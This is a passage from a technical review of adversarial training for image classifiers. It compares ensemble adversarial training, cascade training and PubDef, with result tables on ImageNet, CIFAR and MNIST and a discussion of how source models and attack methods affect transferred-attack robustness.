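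Kurakin's *Adversarially trained ImageNet models* provides public weights for all three networks, along with two others trained only on attacks computed from themselves. Its test script can run Step-LL with or without a random first step, but no multi-step attack. Hugging Face's *Ensemble Adversarial Inception ResNet v2* explains how to load that network in timm, a library of image models.

### A bound on future attacks

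Training on a few static models is useful only if the resistance extends to attacks from other models. Tramèr and colleagues borrowed a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another. They simplified the problem by assuming that the network trains only on N attacked images, split equally among the static models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of the given architecture then satisfies

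$$\big|\hat{R}_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{new}}\big| \;\le\; \text{disc} + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here R̂_train is the average loss on the training attacks and R_new is the expected loss on attacks from a new attacker. The Rademacher complexity R_N measures how easily the architecture can fit random labels, and it shrinks as N grows.

The discrepancy, disc, measures how much the new attacks differ from the training attacks. For each static model, any two networks of the architecture give the same answer on some fraction of the images attacked through that model, and on some fraction of the images from the new attacker. The discrepancy for that static model is the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of networks, and disc is the average of these discrepancies over the static models. It is small when networks that differ in their resistance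 to the training attacks differ in much the same way in their resistance to the new ones.

The theorem gives a precise condition for success, but little assurance about a real ImageNet network. An architecture with millions of weights can almost certainly produce two networks that agree on one set of attacks and disagree on another, which would push the discrepancy towards its maximum of 1. Tramèr and colleagues did not estimate the discrepancy. They wrote that stronger guarantees appeared out of reach for ImageNet, and they relied on experiments instead.

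### Results against held-out models

Tramèr and colleagues used five attack methods: Step-LL, Step-LL with a random first step, FGSM, I-FGSM and a version of PGD whose loss is based on the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score. They applied each method to each of the three held-out models and to all three combined, for a total of 20 attacks. Each attack altered 10,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 16.

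The table gives error rates in per cent. The last two columns give each network's error rates under whichever of the 20 attacks caused it the most errors. An image counts as a top-5 error only if the true label is missing from the network's five most probable answers.

| Network and training | Clean images | Own Step-LL attacks | Worst transferred attack | Worst transferred attack, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
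| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 24.5 |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 | 17.4 |
| Inception v3, two static models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 11.2 |
| Inception v3, three static models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 10.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 17.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 11.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two static models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 7.9 |

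Adding attacks from static models to training roughly halved the extra error caused by the worst transferred attack. After ordinary adversarial training, which used only the model's own attacks, this attack raised Inception v3's error rate by 18.8 percentage points over its rate on clean images. The increase was 10.4 points when training also used attacks from two static models, and 9.2 points with three. For Inception ResNet v2, the increase fell from 14.7 to 6.8 points.

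Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 2.2 points for Inception v3 and 0.4 points for Inception ResNet v2. Some of this drop may come from other changes, since the Inception v3 runs with static models also used smaller batches and lasted longer than Kurakin and colleagues' run. The better results of Inception ResNet v2 fit an earlier finding by Kurakin and colleagues. They varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number and found that larger adversarially trained networks were consistently more robust to single-step attacks.

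With 10,000 test images, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.9 points either way, so the gains of 6.8 to 7.5 points over ordinary adversarial training are too large to be explained by which images were drawn. Tramèr and colleagues report only one network per configuration, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

"Worst" here means the single attack with the highest overall error rate. The model will classify some images correctly under that attack but misclassify them under one of the other 19, so an attacker who could try all 20 on each image would cause more errors than the table shows.

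The choice of attacks matters more, because none of the multi-step attacks transferred well. The attack with a random first step also transferred poorly, so FGSM was the strongest of the five. Combining the three held-out models did not produce stronger attacks either. Later researchers designed attacks to transfer, and these raised the error to at least 78 per cent on all of these networks.

An earlier draft of the paper gives a rough idea of how much the choice of attacks affects the figures. In that draft, Tramèr and colleagues transferred only Step-LL and its randomised version, both from Inception v4. The highest error was 36.5 per cent for the Inception v3 trained on its own attacks, 30.4 per cent with two static models and 29.6 per cent with three. Moving to 20 attacks raised all three figures by about four points and left the differences between them almost unchanged.

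Tramèr and colleagues also tested both ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks on attacks computed on Inception ResNet v2 and found similar results. This is a further held-out test only for the network with two static models, because the one with three had trained on attacks from an Inception ResNet v2. They also tried attacks from one ensemble-trained network on another, since an attacker who knows the procedure could train a similar network. The Inception v3 with two static models resisted attacks computed on the one with three.

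### Decoupling or diversity

Static models decouple the attacks from the network being trained and add variety to the perturbations used in training. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that decoupling brought the main benefit. Their evidence was that the third static model lowered the worst error on transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, less than the sampling error, while the error on the network's own Step-LL attacks rose from 30.0 to 43.3 per cent.

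The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a third static source adds little once an Inception v3 has two. It cannot separate the effect of decoupling from that of diversity, because adding the third model increased both. The third model introduced a new architecture and cut the share of attacks computed on the network being trained from a third to a quarter. If decoupling were the main benefit and more of it helped, the error on transferred attacks should have fallen further. A cleaner experiment would hold the network's own share of attacks constant and vary the number of static models used for the rest.

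The jump to 43.3 per cent can also be read in two ways. Tramèr and colleagues treated it as a loss of robustness, which they attributed to the network having trained less often on its own attacks. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) adopts this explanation and also reports that groups of networks that classify images jointly were less robust when each member trained on attacks against itself than when they trained on attacks against the whole group. That result favours computing attacks on the system that an attacker will face, although it does not involve static models.

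But part of the increase in error must come from a stronger Step-LL attack, because a single gradient step came much closer to the strength of a multi-step attack with three static models than with two. Tramèr and colleagues also used the networks' weights to run better attacks, Iter-LL and the randomised Step-LL. Against these, the ensemble-trained networks had error rates similar to those of the Inception v3 trained only on its own attacks. That network's 26.6 per cent error against Step-LL had made it look more robust than it was, which accounts for much of the apparent loss of robustness from ensemble training.

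A replication on MNIST comes closer to separating the two effects. Tramèr and colleagues trained four architectures for 12 epochs on FGSM attacks computed from the network itself, from the network and one static model of the same architecture, or from the network and three static models of different architectures. They tested each network with 12 attacks, computing FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD on fresh copies of all four architectures. The budget was 0.3 of the pixel range. The table gives the percentage error rate under the worst attack.

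| Architecture | Own attacks only | One static model | Three static models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 10.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 8.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| C, convolutional | 29.3 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| D, fully connected | 32.5 | 38.6 | 29.8 |

For A and C, a single static model with the same architecture produced most of the improvement. This is better evidence for decoupling than the ImageNet comparison, because no new architecture was added. But one static model made D worse, and only three different ones helped, cutting its average error over the 12 attacks from 23.5 to 15.6 per cent.

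The amount of gradient masking may explain the difference. Training A and C on their own attacks had made FGSM almost ineffective against them, so decoupling had a lot of masking to correct. D's gradients had stayed more informative, so static models could help mainly by adding variety to the attacks. B randomly drops some input pixels during training, which had already limited the masking.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Tramèr and colleagues warn in the notes to their MNIST code that results can vary by a few per cent between runs, as graphics cards do not always compute identically. The experiment also has a milder form of the ImageNet experiment's flaw, since going from one static model to three reduces the share of attacks computed on the network itself from half to a quarter.

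The 12-attack test is a weak test of attacks from unfamiliar sources, because three of its four architectures had also supplied training attacks. The earlier draft reports a stricter test, in which Tramèr and colleagues trained a network of architecture A using attacks from static models of architectures A, C and D, then tested it only on attacks computed from architecture B. After 12 epochs, its error was 3.9 per cent on FGSM examples and 6.2 per cent on I-FGSM examples, compared with 15.5 and 13.5 per cent for a network trained only on its own attacks. Both networks had an error of 0.7 per cent on clean examples.

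The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* takes the opposite view of what matters. It recommends more source models and more varied ones, and suggests that ordinary static models may share too many weaknesses to be good sources. However, the methods it cites for increasing variety were designed to make it harder for one attack to fool every network in a group that defends jointly, which is a different problem from choosing attacks to train a single network. D's results on MNIST are more direct evidence for the survey's position.

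### How much gradient masking remained

Tramèr and colleagues measured masking as before, by the loss from Step-LL as a share of the loss from a multi-step attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Own attacks only | Two static models | Three static models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 19% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 17% | 8% | 14% | – |

Training with two static models recovered half of the lost attack strength in Inception v3 and two thirds in Inception ResNet v2. Training with three recovered almost all of it in Inception v3. This is the clearest benefit of the third model, which barely changed the error under transferred attacks.

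The first draft claimed that ensemble adversarial training removed gradient masking in all cases, while the published version claims only that it reduced masking. Tramèr and colleagues made the stronger claim because a network's own Step-LL attacks were now at least roughly as harmful as those from Inception v4. The Inception v3 trained with two static models had an error rate of 30.0 per cent on its own attacks and 30.4 per cent on those from Inception v4. This standard for showing that masking is gone is too low. On an ordinary Inception v3, the network's own attacks are far more harmful than transferred ones, so similar error rates suggest that some masking remains.

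### Counting adversarial directions

Error rates measure only how often an attack succeeds, so Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how much room an attacker has around each image. They counted mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool the network within the budget. A large count means that harmful changes lie in many unrelated directions.

Testing every direction is impossible, so they looked for perturbations that partly follow the gradient. FGSM follows its sign at every pixel, but perpendicular perturbations cannot all do that. Suppose k of them each move every pixel by the full budget, and each has a cosine similarity of at least α with the FGSM perturbation. By Pythagoras's theorem the squares of these similarities add up to at most 1, so

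$$k\alpha^2 \le 1, \qquad \alpha \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For k = 4, a simple pattern reaches this limit. A plus means moving a pixel in the direction that FGSM would, and a minus means moving it the opposite way:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation 1 | + | + | + | − |
| Perturbation 2 | + | + | − | + |
| Perturbation 3 | + | − | + | + |
| Perturbation 4 | − | + | + | + |

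Any two rows match at two pixels and differ at two, so they are perpendicular. Each row matches FGSM's sign at three pixels and has the opposite sign at one, so its similarity to FGSM is one half. Repeating the pattern across a whole image gives four perpendicular perturbations, each with about half of FGSM's effect on the loss if the loss is roughly linear. Similar patterns, called regular Hadamard matrices, exist for 16, 36, 64 and 100 perturbations. With 100, each perturbation matches FGSM's sign at only 55 of every 100 pixels and has a tenth of its effect. If all 100 can fool a network, the network is very fragile around that image.

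Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to 500 correctly classified images at budgets of 4, 10 and 16, searching for at most 100 directions per image. For the ordinary Inception v3, they found more than 50 adversarial directions for 30 per cent of the images. For the network trained only on its own attacks, at budgets of 10 and above, about 80 per cent of images had no adversarial direction and most of the others had 90 or more. For the Inception v3 with two static models, only a small fraction of images had many directions.

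Tramèr and colleagues took the low count as a sign of a more robust network, but a misleading gradient can also lower the count. For the network trained only on its own attacks, the method found no adversarial examples around four fifths of the images. Yet Iter-LL had reduced that network's accuracy almost to zero, so nearly all of those images must have had adversarial examples nearby. The network with two static models had recovered only half of the lost attack strength, and Iter-LL fooled it about as often. Its low count shows that few harmful perturbations lie close to the gradient's direction, while many others remain within the budget.

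## Choosing the source models and the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues used well-known ImageNet networks with ordinary training as their static source models and attacked them with Step-LL. Later researchers tried other sources and found that how a source was trained matters a great deal, perhaps more than its architecture.

### The condition for resisting a future attack

The domain-adaptation bound that Tramèr and colleagues borrowed, their Theorem 5, gives a criterion for choosing sources. Training on more attacked images shrinks every term of the bound except the discrepancy, because attacking more images through the same static models does not make those models any more like the new attacker's. For k static models, the discrepancy is

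$$\text{disc} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\max_{h_1,h_2}\Big|P_i\big[h_1(x)=h_2(x)\big]-P_{\text{new}}\big[h_1(x)=h_2(x)\big]\Big|$$

Here h₁ and h₂ are any two networks of the chosen architecture. P_i is the probability that they give the same answer on an image attacked through static model i, and P_new is the corresponding probability for the new attack.

The formula compares networks' predictions with each other rather than with the true labels, but it can still bound a change in accuracy. Suppose h₂ labels every image correctly. Then h₁ agrees with h₂ exactly when h₁ is right, so the two probabilities are h₁'s accuracies on the old and new attacks. The discrepancy for that static model is therefore at least as large as the change in h₁'s accuracy. Roughly, a small discrepancy means that networks rank similarly in robustness under the new attack and the training attacks.

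With real attacks, changing the source model can reverse which of two defended networks is more accurate. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na and colleagues tested two defended CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture on I-FGSM attacks at a budget of 16. On attacks computed from an ordinary network, the first network's accuracy was 70.5 per cent and the second's was 56.4. On attacks computed from a network with ensemble adversarial training, the first's was 27.9 per cent and the second's was 61.1. The first network's accuracy differs by 42.6 points between the two attacks, so the discrepancy between the attacks is at least 0.426, provided some network of that architecture could label both sets correctly. The theorem would therefore give a developer who trained only on the first kind of attack almost no assurance about the second kind.

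An attacker can produce such reversals deliberately. The theorem covers any new attack, even one that exceeds the perturbation budget, but the attacker chooses the attack after the developer has chosen the source models. Suppose a network scores 95 per cent on its training attacks, and an attacker who has its weights finds altered images that reduce its accuracy to zero. The discrepancy is then at least 0.95, so the bound is true but useless. An attacker without the weights has fewer options but can still switch to a different source model or a better attack method. The informal version of the theorem bounds the error if the new attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the static ones, but the developer cannot guarantee this through the choice of static models.

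Because the bound contains an absolute value, the discrepancy also grows when the new attack is weaker than the training attacks, which does not harm the defender. A large discrepancy therefore does not prove that a defence will fail. It is still useful to train on attacks similar to those an attacker is likely to use, but to do so a developer has to know what makes attacks from two sources similar.

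### Attacks from a network that is already defended

Na and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10, some in the ordinary way and some on Step-LL attacks computed from the network being trained, as Kurakin and colleagues had done. They then transferred attacks between networks with different initial weights, at a budget of 16. The table gives the target's accuracy in per cent, so a low figure means the attack transferred well.

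| Target | FGSM from ordinary source | FGSM from defended source | I-FGSM from ordinary source | I-FGSM from defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2 | 31.6 | 2.7 | 60.1 |
| Defended | 66.7 | 82.7 | 55.8 | 28.5 |

Single-step attacks from a defended source are weak against both targets, which is the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet. Multi-step attacks transfer well between two ordinary networks and between two defended ones, but poorly from one kind to the other. Na and colleagues also measured the perturbations directly and found that those from two defended networks were more alike than those from a defended and an ordinary network.

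A static model with ordinary training is therefore a poor stand-in for an attacker who owns a defended network. Na and colleagues' remedy, cascade adversarial training, works in three steps:

1. Train a first network on Step-LL attacks computed on itself.
2. Compute I-FGSM attacks on the finished network for the CIFAR-10 training images, at every budget from 1 to 16.
3. Train a second network from scratch on a random mixture of these stored attacks and Step-LL attacks computed on the second network itself.

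The second network starts from the same initial weights as the first. Na and colleagues wanted the stored attacks to resemble those that the new network would be vulnerable to, and in deep networks, different initial weights made the perturbations less alike.

They also used a second technique, the "unified embedding" of the title. The embedding is the list of numbers a network computes just before its final layer. An extra penalty in the loss pulls the embedding of each attacked image towards that of the clean original, so that small changes to the pixels affect the answer less.

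The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of 110-layer networks trained in five ways. The FGSM and I-FGSM columns cover white-box attacks, with the budget in brackets. The last column covers the most damaging of seven sets of I-FGSM attacks transferred from separately trained networks, at a budget of 16.

| Training | Clean | FGSM (16) | I-FGSM (2) | I-FGSM (4) | Worst transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
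| Own attacks only | 92.3 | 95.2 | 59.4 | 9.2 | 27.9 |
| Ensemble | 92.3 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 21.1 | 54.7 |
| Cascade | 92.3 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 33.4 | 56.4 |
| Ensemble with embedding penalty | 91.3 | 54.5 | 66.8 | 38.3 | 67.7 |
| Cascade with embedding penalty | 91.5 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 |

Cascade training did better than ensemble training against multi-step attacks computed from the network's own weights, with or without the embedding penalty. Against transferred attacks it had no clear advantage, doing slightly better without the penalty and slightly worse with it. The ensemble networks trained on single-step attacks from ordinary networks, while the cascade networks trained on multi-step attacks from a defended one, so the gain could come from the extra steps, the defended source, or both.

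None of these networks is robust by the standards of online adversarial training. Na and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's strong optimisation attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The cascade network with the penalty withstood changes of up to 4 on only 15 of 100 test images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* could not lower the claimed robustness, but reported it as 16 per cent for a budget of about 4. Networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70 per cent at that budget.

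The plain cascade network did worst against attacks from an ordinary network, a kind of source its training had not included. Na and colleagues suggested drawing attacks from both ordinary and defended networks.

### PubDef's attacker

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) built their defence, *PubDef*, from such a mixture. They first decided which attacker to defend against. They argued that white-box robustness greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, and that an operator can stop many attacks by other means, such as keeping the weights secret, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious ones. These measures don't stop someone who downloads a public model, attacks it and submits the resulting image to the operator's model.

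PubDef defends against an attacker who has full access to every public model trained for the same task and knows the published attack methods. The defender knows the same public models. The attacker can submit altered images but cannot refine them through repeated queries, and cannot train or fine-tune a network. Tramèr and colleagues define a stronger black-box attacker, who may train a local model in any way.

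With *s* public models and *a* attack methods, the attacker can choose among *s* × *a* pairs of one source model and one attack method. This makes the contest a finite game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the attacked images and the attacker's payoff is the negative of that accuracy.

In the simplest version, the defender also has a fixed list of options. Sitawarin and colleagues used PGD to generate attacks from four public CIFAR-10 models, then trained four networks, each on the attacks from one model. Each network did well against attacks from the model it had trained on and worse against the others. If the defender always used the same network, the attacker would pick the source model whose attacks that network handled worst, so the defender does better to choose among the four at random. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that each side has a best set of probabilities,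 which linear programming can find. When both sides use these probabilities, the defender's accuracy is 73.0 per cent.

A defender need not train a separate network for each attack, though. One network can train on all of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{sa} \pi_i \, L\big(\theta, x^{adv}_i, y\big) \Big]$$

Here x_i^adv is the image altered by the i-th pair of source and method, and π_i is the probability that the attacker uses that pair. No efficient way to solve this larger game is known, but training under the crude assumption that the attacker picks each of the four sources equally often still gave a network with accuracies of 96.3, 90.4, 94.6 and 96.0 per cent against attacks from those sources. Training one network on all four attacks worked far better than choosing at random among four networks each trained on one attack.

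PubDef computes every training attack on static models, whereas ensemble adversarial training also attacks the network being trained. PubDef's developers can therefore prepare all the attacks in advance, which they estimate roughly halves the training time on ImageNet.

### One source for each kind of training

Training on every public model would be expensive, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that a few well-chosen ones did nearly as well. They tried different ways of sorting the models and concluded that training procedure mattered most. Their four groups are ordinary models, models adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel, models adversarially trained against changes of limited total size (measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and models trained to cope with corruptions such as noise. They chose the sources as follows:

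1. From each of the two adversarially trained groups, take the public model most robust to white-box attacks of its own kind. Take the most corruption-robust model from the fourth group and any ordinary model from the first.
2. Measure the defended network's accuracy against attacks transferred from every public model.
3. If some other model in a group produces attacks that lower accuracy significantly more than those from the chosen one, put it in the chosen one's place.

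The researchers kept their first choice on CIFAR-10 but made one replacement each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also had only three groups, because public models trained against L2-limited changes were hard to obtain.

Each source model was attacked with 10 steps of PGD from several random starting points, and four adversarial versions of every training image were stored. Using one version instead of four lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

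They also tried six ways of setting the weights π_i. The simplest draws one source at random for each training step, much as Tramèr and colleagues did. Others train on all the sources at once, on those that currently cause the greatest loss, or on all of them with weights that follow the recent loss or error rate. On CIFAR-10, the random draw worked about as well as any other method. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst attack was 58.6 per cent with the random draw, 62.3 per cent with equal weights on all sources, and 63.0 per cent with weights that followed the loss.

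### Results with 24 sources and 11 attack methods

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models, 12 ordinary and 12 robustly trained, and attacked each with 11 methods, for a total of 264 attacks. The methods ranged from plain PGD to several designed to transfer. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under the single attack that lowered accuracy the most. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust ones of the same architecture on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

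| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

On ImageNet, PubDef lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy and classified 63.0 per cent of images correctly under the worst attack. The adversarially trained network lost 17.4 points and classified 36.2 per cent correctly. Its developers wanted it to resist white-box attacks, which is harder, so the comparison shows how much a defender can gain by assuming a weaker attacker.

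The 63.0 per cent is slightly inflated because it is the best result among six training losses, picked using the same attacks as the final score. The worst of the six still reached 57.3 per cent.

More seriously, the adversarially trained networks used for comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are also among the 24 public source models. Unless Sitawarin and colleagues excluded each network's own attacks when testing it, these networks faced attacks computed on their own weights and PubDef did not, which would exaggerate PubDef's lead. The CIFAR-10 comparison, where PubDef leads by 19.8 points, does not have this problem.

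Sitawarin and colleagues also compared PubDef with DVERGE and TRS, two methods that train a group of networks to have different weaknesses and classify jointly. With adversarial training added, TRS was the better of the two and reached 66.7 per cent accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10. The comparison left out ensemble adversarial training, the method most similar to PubDef, so the results do not show how much of PubDef's gain over that method comes from the choice of source models.

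The next table shows how well the defence carried over to attacks absent from training. PGD was the only method used in training.

| Source model | Attack method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | PGD | 90.3 | 52.6 | 70.6 |
| New | PGD | 90.3 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Used in training | New | 90.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| New | New | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

Accuracy against all 264 attacks was less than two points lower than against the three or four training attacks on the CIFAR datasets, and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. On ImageNet, a new attack method reduced accuracy more than a new source model did, so training on a second attack method might help more than adding a fourth source model. The new source models were not entirely new, however, because the replacement step had already measured attacks from every public model and used the results to change the selection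 on ImageNet.

### How much each group contributes

To find out which sources mattered, Sitawarin and colleagues left out one group at a time on CIFAR-10.

| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Without the ordinary model | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| Without the model trained against per-pixel changes | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| Without the L2-trained model | 95.0 | 60.1 |
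| Without the corruption-robust model | 94.9 | 56.9 |

In every case, the most damaging attack came from the missing group. Leaving out a group also removes one source, so the test was repeated with an extra source from another group to keep the total at four. The pattern held, although the loss from dropping the corruption-robust group became noticeably smaller.

Protection does not transfer equally between the groups. A network trained only on attacks from the L2-trained source kept over 80 per cent accuracy against attacks from models trained against per-pixel changes, but training on attacks from those models gave little protection against attacks from the L2-trained source. Similarly, a network trained only on attacks from the corruption-robust source kept over 80 per cent accuracy against attacks from ordinary models. Training on either the L2-trained or the corruption-robust source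 alone gave over 55 per cent accuracy under the worst of all the attacks.

The L2-trained group made a difference of 28.5 points on CIFAR-10, but neither the defender nor the attacker had L2-trained models in the ImageNet experiment. The 63.0 per cent measured there therefore does not apply to an attacker who finds or obtains one.

Accuracy under attack depended heavily on how the sources were selected. With sources drawn at random, CIFAR-10 networks averaged 62.9 per cent under the worst attack, below the adversarially trained network's 68.8. Drawing one source at random from each group raised the average to 77.3, and the full procedure raised it to 88.6. Once each group had its chosen source, going from 4 sources to 8, 12 or all 24 raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

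This may explain why Tramèr and colleagues gained so little from a third static model. All their static models had ordinary training, so the third only added another architecture from the same group. PubDef's results suggest that diversity can matter greatly when the source models are trained in different ways.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that a few sources are enough because transferred attacks occupy only a small part of the space of possible perturbations. Across all the attacks on CIFAR-10, perturbations within the two adversarially trained groups had average cosine similarities of 0.23 and 0.24, which is high for vectors with thousands of components. For three images, they also found that about 15 independent directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in each group's perturbations.

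That number is less striking than it sounds, because a group with four sources and 11 methods supplies only 44 perturbations per image, which cannot span more than 44 directions. The explanation also fits ordinary models poorly. Their perturbations had an average similarity of only 0.04, yet PubDef also resisted attacks from new ordinary models. Some of that variety may come from the group having 12 sources instead of four.

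### Attackers that PubDef excludes

An attacker who has the weights can bring PubDef's accuracy to 0 per cent by running white-box PGD for enough steps. Sitawarin and colleagues say that the method suits only models whose weights stay secret, and that anyone who ships a model to users should expect attackers to extract its weights.

An attacker can also fool a model by querying it repeatedly. The Square attack makes random changes to an image and keeps those that lower the probability the model returns for the correct label. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries per image, with and without an existing defence that adds random noise to each input. The defence uses the stronger of the two noise levels tested.

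| Network | Clean | After 1,000 queries | Clean, with noise | After 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.2 | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3 | 67.3 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 8.8 | 88.9 | 79.8 |

PubDef needs the noise to withstand query attacks, and with it does slightly better against them than the adversarially trained network. But the noise lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 7.2 points, so its lead on that measure shrinks from 10.8 points to 3.9. An operator who must defend against queries as well as transferred attacks therefore loses much of the method's appeal. Without noise, PubDef scored 32.3 per cent on ImageNet after 1,000 queries, against 57.6 for the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.3 per cent, lower than an ordinary network's 1.8.

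PubDef also assumes that attackers will not train their own source model. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-financed attacker could get past the defence by training one on collected images, either paying people to label them or using the target's own answers as labels. They did not measure how far this would lower accuracy. Na and colleagues' results suggest that another network trained by PubDef's procedure would be a particularly effective source. None of the 24 test sources had been trained that way. PubDef's code is public, so an attacker could train such a network, and if anyone published its weights, even an attacker limited to public models could use it.

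### Later evidence on defended sources

Two large studies have since compared ordinary and defended sources. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used 36 ImageNet architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and transferred a multi-step attack from four small architectures to eight larger ones at a budget of 16. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attack methods on 181 models across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a budget of 4 on ImageNet. The table gives average error rates on ImageNet in per cent. Fenaux and colleagues used three defended sources, and the table includes the one of intermediate robustness.

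| Source | Target | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| Defended | Ordinary | 73.4 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary | Defended | 51.9 | 30.0 |
| Defended | Defended | 86.8 | 32.6 |

Both studies found that defended sources are better for attacking defended targets, as Na and colleagues had found on a much smaller scale. On ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues also found the defended source better, but Fenaux and colleagues found it far worse. The fourfold difference in budget or the choice of attack methods may explain this, but neither study tested either explanation.

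The size of the effect also varies between datasets. In Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet test, defended networks already misclassified 28.3 per cent of clean images, so switching from an ordinary to a defended source raised the added error only from 1.7 to 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack from an ordinary source added 4.6 points of error to the defended targets, and the strongest from a defended source added 17.2. A developer who tests a defended network only with attacks from ordinary models can therefore underestimate the added error several-fold. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) extends the question to purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches a classifier, and to the visual encoders of vision-language models.

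Fenaux and colleagues also used ten source models that varied widely in robustness to attack defended CIFAR-10 networks, and found no consistent relation between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. The most robust public model in a group is thus a convenient starting point for PubDef's selection but not necessarily the most useful source, so the replacement step matters more than it might seem.

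They also treated the choice as a game, but a smaller one in which each side decides only whether to use a defended network. For one attack method on ImageNet, a defender who always used a defended network had an expected error of 36.4 per cent. Secretly using an ordinary network about a fifth of the time lowered this to 36.1 per cent, because the attacker could no longer be sure the target was defended. Across all nine methods and both datasets, this secrecy never lowered the expected error by more than about one percentage point. Such secrecy is hardly worth the trouble compared with training on several sources, which made a much larger difference for PubDef.

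### Combining several sources

PubDef trains on attacks from each source separately. A developer can also attack several models jointly, looking for one perturbation that fools them all. *CARE* (2024), a study of security applications, found that training on joint attacks from a group of neural networks stopped more than 95 per cent of attacks, compared with 80 per cent when the training attacks were transferred from a single network.

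Attackers can also combine models. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three combinations of four public models, one from each group, with all 11 attack methods. The best of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7 per cent accuracy, so it was weaker than the best single-model attack, which left it with 88.6 per cent.

Four models may be too few for a fair test. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 20 public ImageNet networks as sources for attacks on eight other models and defences, including two of the networks from Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble training. With a standard multi-step attack at a budget of 16, a fixed set of four sources succeeded 72.6 per cent of the time on average. Using all 20 at every step raised this to 93.2 per cent but took five times as much computing time and memory. Drawing a new set of four from the 20 at each step raised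 it to 88.4 per cent, with the same computing time and memory as the fixed set.

Such an attacker needs only public models, trains nothing and sends no queries, so it fits PubDef's assumptions. Yang and colleagues did not include a PubDef network among their targets. Their 20 sources were standard pre-trained networks, with no defended models, although Na and colleagues' results suggest using defended sources against a defended target.

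## Computing and storing the attacks in advance, and what it saves

Computing the attacks on static models before training removes most attack gradient computations from the training loop and frees the memory that the static models would occupy. But the attacks take time to generate and space to store, and the developer has to make some choices before training that are hard to change later.

How much time precomputing attacks can save depends mainly on how many steps the attack takes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that computing attacks took 1,813 of the 2,027 minutes of online adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. Precomputing a single-step attack would save much less time.

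Counting gradient computations can also overstate the saving. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), an epoch of training a ResNet-50 took 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD and 19.25 seconds with ordinary training. PGD training therefore took 6.4 times as long, although it uses 21 times as many forward and backward passes. Part of the difference may come from work that both kinds of training share, such as loading the images.

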